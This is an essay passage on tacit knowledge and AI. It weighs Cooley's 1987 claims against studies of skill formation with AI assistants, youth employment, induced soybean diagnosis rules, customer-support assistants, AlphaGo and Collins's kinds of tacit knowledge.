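Unlike experienced doctors, who already have a skill to lose, beginners still have to acquire one. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic with 52 programmers. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library they had never used. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution, and half could use only the instructions and web searches. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

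The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation. They were not significantly faster, because some of them spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was widest in finding faults in code. The group without AI had run into a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and had needed to work out what caused them.

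Averages hide large differences in how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and repair code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
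| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own way of working, so the keener ones may have asked better questions. The trial also lasted only about an hour, and the participants had no need to know Trio afterwards. The quiz left out code writing, so it tested something closer to propositional knowledge than to the practised skill Cooley had in mind, although fault-finding involves some of both.

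Two other studies point in a similar direction. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. People also asked more often when help was cheap. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this did not hold for those who had qualified for elite contests. Perhaps those who qualify use AI to practise more, while others use it to avoid practising.

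Some beginners use AI without losing skill. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), novices who had an AI code generator during training got further and made fewer errors than those who did not. When both groups then worked without it, they did about equally well. A week later the group that had trained with it did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. Shen and Tamkin also note that in call centres, consulting, legal work and writing, less experienced workers tend to gain most from AI. But those gains are in what people produce with AI's help. In one experiment Shen and Tamkin cite, non-technical consultants could do data science with AI but not after they lost access to it.

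*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the larger question is still open. Controlled experiments can measure what people learn, but only on a small scale. Companies' records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show whether they are learning. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

### Better jobs, but fewer for beginners

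Some sociologists predicted the opposite of deskilling: the computer would give workers an overview of production and turn them into something like managers. Cooley replied that events were disproving this daily, and cited a 1979 trade-magazine report that the ideal operator of a numerically controlled machine had a mental age of twelve. One magazine report is poor evidence about a whole economy. Accounting software supports the more optimistic view, since it took over calculation and left accountants more time for tax strategy. A computer can remove skilled tasks from one job and add them to another, so a few striking cases don't show which happens more often.

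*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used American payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, and sorted occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks AI could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three fifths (0.89 divided by 1.10 is about 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and overall employment held up. Firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

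The researchers do not claim that AI caused this. When they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from about 18 percentage points to 9. Some of the divergence began during the pandemic, before ChatGPT. In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap was about 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll data, and was too small to distinguish from zero. But SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

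Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by the kind of knowledge they need. Young people's employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely on codified knowledge, which is found in textbooks and procedures, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. The measures are rough, since the researchers used required work experience and on-the-job training as proxies for tacit knowledge, and the result for codified knowledge is not significant once they account for education.

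If the pattern is real, it fits Cooley's belief in the value of tacit knowledge better than his prediction about who would suffer. He expected computers to reduce experienced designers to routine work, but in these data experienced workers have kept their jobs and beginners have had trouble getting hired. Payroll records cannot show whether the work has become more routine. The pattern could also cause problems for employers later, because people acquire tacit knowledge largely by doing a job, and a firm that hires fewer 23-year-olds now will have fewer experienced people of its own in ten years.

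## Have machines that learn from examples acquired tacit knowledge?

New employees pick up much of their tacit knowledge by working through cases. Programs can learn from cases too, which Cooley's 1987 article does not consider. If experts cannot state everything they know, interviews will not extract it all. But to conclude that no machine can have the rest, Cooley would also have needed to assume that machines can get knowledge only from statements. This was roughly true of MYCIN and similar programs, so his argument worked well against them. It is false of machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules that people have written.

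### Learning without a stated rule

Suppose a program must decide whether feverish patients need urgent treatment. For each patient it receives two numbers: how many degrees Celsius their temperature is above 37, and how strongly their neck resists bending, on a scale from 0 to 10. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. A total near 1 means "urgent" and a total near 0 means "not urgent". The programmer sets both weights to 0.1 at first, as a guess.

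The first patient has 2 degrees of fever and a neck resistance of 3, so the total is 0.5. An experienced doctor judged this patient urgent, so the total should have been 1. The program raises each weight in proportion to the error and to the patient's number for that symptom, so the fever weight becomes 0.12 and the neck weight 0.13. The same patient would now score 0.63. The next patient has 3 degrees of fever and a neck resistance of 0, and the doctor diagnosed flu. The total is 0.36 when it should be 0, so the program lowers the fever weight to about 0.10. It leaves the neck weight unchanged because a resistance of 0 added nothing to the error.

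After thousands of patients, the weights settle at values that make the sum match the doctor's judgements as closely as such a simple sum can, even though the doctor never had to say how much a stiff neck should count.

A neural network contains many such sums, arranged in layers. Each result goes through a simple function and then feeds the next layer. A procedure called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the final error and adjusts the weights accordingly. *An Overview of Some Recent Machine Learning Research and Applications* (Metfessel and O'Rorke, 1990) describes how units in the middle layers come to detect features. A network that starts from the pixels of a photograph may therefore not need anyone to decide beforehand what to measure. Language models learn from text in much the same way. The model predicts the next word, and the word that actually follows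 is used to correct the model.

### The soybean experiment

In Cooley's day, researchers were already using examples to get round the interview problem. Some builders of expert systems had little patience with the philosophy behind that problem. In *A Discourse on AI and Society* (2020), O'Neill, Stapleton and colleagues quote Cooley's story of asking a leading American professor, who was developing medical systems, about Polanyi. The professor replied that Polanyi was "a pain in the arse".

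Donald Michie, who had run a machine-intelligence laboratory at Edinburgh, took the problem more seriously. In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, Michie (1985) reported that the more complex a skill was, the less of it experts could explain, although he gave no figures. He therefore agreed with Cooley about experts, but he pointed out that they train apprentices more by showing them a carefully ordered series of examples than by reciting rules. He thought a program could learn from examples too.

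His main evidence was a comparison, published in 1980, of two ways of building a rule base for diagnosing soybean diseases. Michalski and Chilausky, at the University of Illinois, wrote one set of rules from plant pathology experts' descriptions of how they made a diagnosis. A program derived the other set from several hundred diagnosed cases. The paper covered 15 diseases and 35 features of the plants and their surroundings, according to the computer scientist Raymond Mooney (1990).

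A 1983 report on the advisory system that grew out of this work explains the two kinds of rule. Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, divided each expert rule into main signs, which supplied 80 per cent of the evidence, and confirming signs, which supplied the rest. The learning program looked for combinations of features that separated one disease from the others. For purple seed stain it produced two alternative patterns, the shorter of which was normal leaves with abnormal seeds of normal size. The researchers then ran both sets on 340 cases:

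| Result | Rules from experts | Rules induced from cases |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis among those offered | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis offered | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diagnoses offered | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The experts' rules nearly always put the right disease on the list but much less often put it first. Perhaps the pathologists could name the signs they relied on but couldn't say how much each should count. The formula may also be partly responsible, since the researchers chose the 80–20 split themselves and applied it to every disease.

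Michie gives different figures, 83 per cent for the expert's rules against more than 99 per cent for the machine's on 376 cases, and cites an earlier paper. He adds that the expert, Barry Jacobsen, improved his own rules until they reached 93 per cent, then gave up and adopted the machine's rules as his reference. Jacobsen knew more than he could tell, and the program turned some of that knowledge into propositions he could read and use. This is awkward for Cooley, who had said that such expertise could not be reduced to a rule base, because in this small field a program had largely done it.

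People had still done much of the work beforehand. The researchers chose features that a grower could judge without a microscope, and someone had to look at a leaf and see that its spots had yellow halos. Michie acknowledged that he knew of no way to decide what to measure except to ask a specialist.

The induced rules could also be no better than the cases they came from. Marion Edwards tried to reproduce some of the published results for the experts' rules using a public copy of the data, but could not. In a note passed on by Bloedorn (1992) in *Soybean data explanation*, Edwards describes a leaf disease for which the expert's rule required normal or heavy rain and the induced rule normal or light rain. The public data matched the induced rule, but another set of cases from Michalski matched the expert's. Edwards could not tell which was right. A pathologist could use knowledge of how the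 disease spreads to try to settle such a question, which a program with only the table of cases cannot do.

Learning programs were on sale before Cooley's article appeared. One called Expert-Ease ran on an ordinary IBM personal computer, and its seller claimed in 1984 that at least 300 major corporations had bought it. Metfessel and O'Rorke describe a trial in Miami in which the program learned from 25 patients with suspected heart attacks and then correctly classified 47 of 50 others.

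### What the best support agents do

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied whether a program could learn good practice from some workers and pass it on to others. They followed 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer was introducing an AI assistant that suggested replies during conversations. Agents got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting for it.

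With the assistant, agents resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. In a 2023 version of the study, the average gain was 14 per cent. Novices and low-skilled agents gained 34 per cent, while the best agents hardly gained at all.

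The researchers argue that the model had learned what the more skilled agents do and was passing it on to the others. This would explain why the best agents gained so little, since the assistant's suggestions were close to what they already did. But beginners have more room to improve with almost any help, and the researchers called their evidence on this point "suggestive". They also found signs that agents learned from using the assistant, which is more encouraging than some of the evidence on skill loss.

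If they are right, the result should still have worried Cooley. He complained in 1987 that programmed machine tools were an attempt to build a skilled worker's intelligence into the machine. Tacit knowledge gave such workers some protection, because a manager who wanted it had to keep employing them. A firm that records enough of its best agents' conversations can copy part of what they know without asking them to explain it.

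### "Totally non-creative"

In the 1987 article, Cooley called people "highly creative" and machines "totally non-creative". Summarising Rosenbrock's work, he also wrote that the human mind excels at pattern recognition, assessing complicated situations and making the "intuitive leap" to new solutions. The contrast was fair for the CAD systems he knew, but he applied it to machines in general.

The claim about pattern recognition has held up least well. People recognise faces and speech without being able to say how, so no interviewer could have collected the rules from them. Programs learned to recognise both once the internet supplied enough labelled pictures and recordings. A column in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, describes this as AI's move from tasks for which people have explicit knowledge to tasks for which they have only tacit knowledge.

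Machines have also made leaps that anyone would call intuitive in a person. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. It had learned from records of human games and then from playing against itself. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to some commentators but turned out to be strong. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human player choosing that move at about one in ten thousand. In 2024 two other DeepMind systems together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Their score reached silver-medal standard, and later systems are stronger.

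Machines that learn from examples have also made progress outside games and proofs. Language models write working software, as the assistant could in Shen and Tamkin's trial, and they draft letters and reports. Go and mathematics may suit machines unusually well, because a computer can check who has won or whether a proof is valid, which lets a program learn from many failed attempts, but no such check exists for letters and reports.

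But people had set the tasks. The rules of Go define a win. Mathematicians had chosen the Olympiad problems, and people translated them into a formal language before the programs began.

The word "totally" was therefore wrong. People may still be better at some kinds of invention, perhaps including choosing a problem worth working on, but Cooley's sharp division between creative people and uncreative machines no longer holds.

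### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Defenders of tacit knowledge can concede part of their position and keep the rest. The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Lowney (2026) sets out and criticises this division in *The Rise of the Machine*.

Relational tacit knowledge is what an expert passes to an apprentice without spelling it out, although further inquiry could make it explicit. The soybean rules are a reasonable example. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, as in riding a bicycle. Collins thinks a machine could in principle ride one too, and that building such a machine would amount to making the skill explicit. Collective tacit knowledge is knowledge of how to behave in a society, which people get by living in it. For example, a martial artist knows that hitting an opponent with a baseball bat would not count as winning the bout. Collins thinks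 only this third kind is beyond machines, at least so far.

Driving shows how hard it is to distinguish the kinds of tacit knowledge. Dreyfus argued that computers would never drive cars, because driving depends on bodily skill that nobody can put into instructions. Collins predicted that they would never drive in traffic, because traffic is social and a driver has to understand what other people expect. Self-driving cars now take passengers through traffic. They may not understand other drivers as people do, but evidently they do not need to understand them that well to drive among them.

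Language models more strongly challenge the idea that machines cannot acquire collective tacit knowledge. One of Collins's examples was that a computer could not tell when somebody had misspelled a word on purpose. Current models can often distinguish a joke from a typing error, because people have written a great deal about how they joke, apologise and complain. But people do not write everything down. A new nurse learns which consultant welcomes a phone call at three in the morning, while a model trained on published text cannot learn this unless somebody tells it or gives it the ward's messages.

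Lacking a body also limits language models, though perhaps only temporarily. A model can explain how to test for a stiff neck, but it would need a hand and sensors to feel the stiffness. Being able to drive a car does not give a machine a doctor's sense of touch.

Lowney disagrees with Collins about what a machine's success shows. Collins thinks a machine that can ride a bicycle shows that the skill was explicable all along. Lowney starts from Polanyi's distinction between relying on clues and attending to what they add up to. He illustrates it with a portrait of the American campaigner Ida B. Wells made from many small photographs. A viewer who studies the individual photographs stops seeing her face. A neural network similarly combines inputs that mean little separately into a meaningful output, so Lowney thinks a successful network copies the structure of tacit knowing without putting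 it into words.

But he does not claim that the network knows anything. On his reading of Polanyi, a knower has to "dwell in" the clues, and living things do this because some outcomes matter to them. In a 2019 editorial in *AI & Society*, Gill takes a related point from Weizenbaum, that people come to know some things only because other people have treated them as human. It is difficult to see how any test of performance could settle whether a machine lacks this, and a patient may reasonably care more about whether the diagnosis is right.

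A doctor who sends a child home has to answer to the parents if the decision is wrong, and may lose the right to practise. A program that makes the same decision faces neither consequence. This difference in responsibility is a good reason to keep a person in charge, but it does not show that the program knows less. It therefore fits the "should not" half of Cooley's claim better than the "cannot" half.

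### Networks that are hard to explain

Jacobsen could read the soybean rules and check them. A modern network has an enormous number of weights, and nobody can learn why it gave a particular answer by reading them. Lowney points out that programmers have no direct access to what the middle layers are doing. Researchers have built tools to explain parts of a network's behaviour, but explaining a large model completely is still very difficult.

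This makes networks similar to the experts who frustrated the knowledge engineers. Both perform well, but outsiders can get only an incomplete explanation of how they do it. The similarity can be dangerous. According to the column in Communications of the ACM, surgical markings next to harmless moles easily misled a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. A dermatologist may also be unable to list every clue behind a diagnosis, but would know that the ink is irrelevant.

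Cooley wanted the London medical system to show family doctors its assumptions. A trained network can overcome his objection that rules leave out too much, but its assumptions are much harder to show.

### The Hudson river test

Cooley returned to these questions in "Insulting Machines", a poem published in *AI & Society* in 2013. He complains that people demean tacit knowledge and revere propositional knowledge, and he sees in this a "species' loss of nerve", echoing the phrase he had quoted from Rosenbrock in 1987. He still regretted that people were ignoring a "human enhancing symbiosis" with machines. He concedes that the machine's calculus may be greater than a man's, but asks whether it will "pass the Sullenberger Hudson river test".

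The test refers to US Airways Flight 1549. In January 2009 the plane hit a flock of geese after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost engine power. Captain Chesley Sullenberger, a former fighter pilot who also flew gliders, landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. O'Neill and colleagues write that "we can be certain" a computer could not have made the landing, and would not even have chosen the river.

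They offer no trial of a computer to support this. They describe simulator tests, without giving a source, in which pilots got back to an airport if they turned at once but failed when investigators added the seconds a pilot would need to decide. These results support Sullenberger's choice, but they are a strange argument against automation, because a computer needs very little time to decide. A computer that recognised the problem immediately might have reached a runway. It is harder to know whether it would recognise a situation that was missing from its training, and one successful landing by an exceptionally experienced pilot doesn't show whether machines, or most pilots, could do so.

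O'Neill and colleagues apply the poem to AI more generally. They say that engineers have so far been unable to build tacit knowledge into machines, and suggest that this "may be the one thing that actually saves us". The first claim was already doubtful in 2020, when programs could recognise faces and speech, and it is much harder to defend now.

Gill had made the case more carefully the year before. He thinks it a fallacy that abundant data and fast computers will let machine learning surpass human judgement, because judgement means finding coherence among conflicting possibilities, and he says nobody can reduce that to calculation. He mostly asserts this, and the soybean and customer-support results count against it wherever past cases are a good guide. He is more convincing when he says that judgement belongs to professional practices that keep changing. When doctors change their minds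 about a treatment, the old records still contain thousands of examples of the previous view, and somebody has to decide that a program should stop learning from them.

The same editorial reports a dissenting view from Massimo Negrotti, one of the journal's founding editors. He suggests that an expert's intuition could be a very fast application of personal rules, and that Dreyfus had not really explained what else it was. He also thinks critics can accept the useful things AI produces even if they are right that it is a poor way to understand human thinking.
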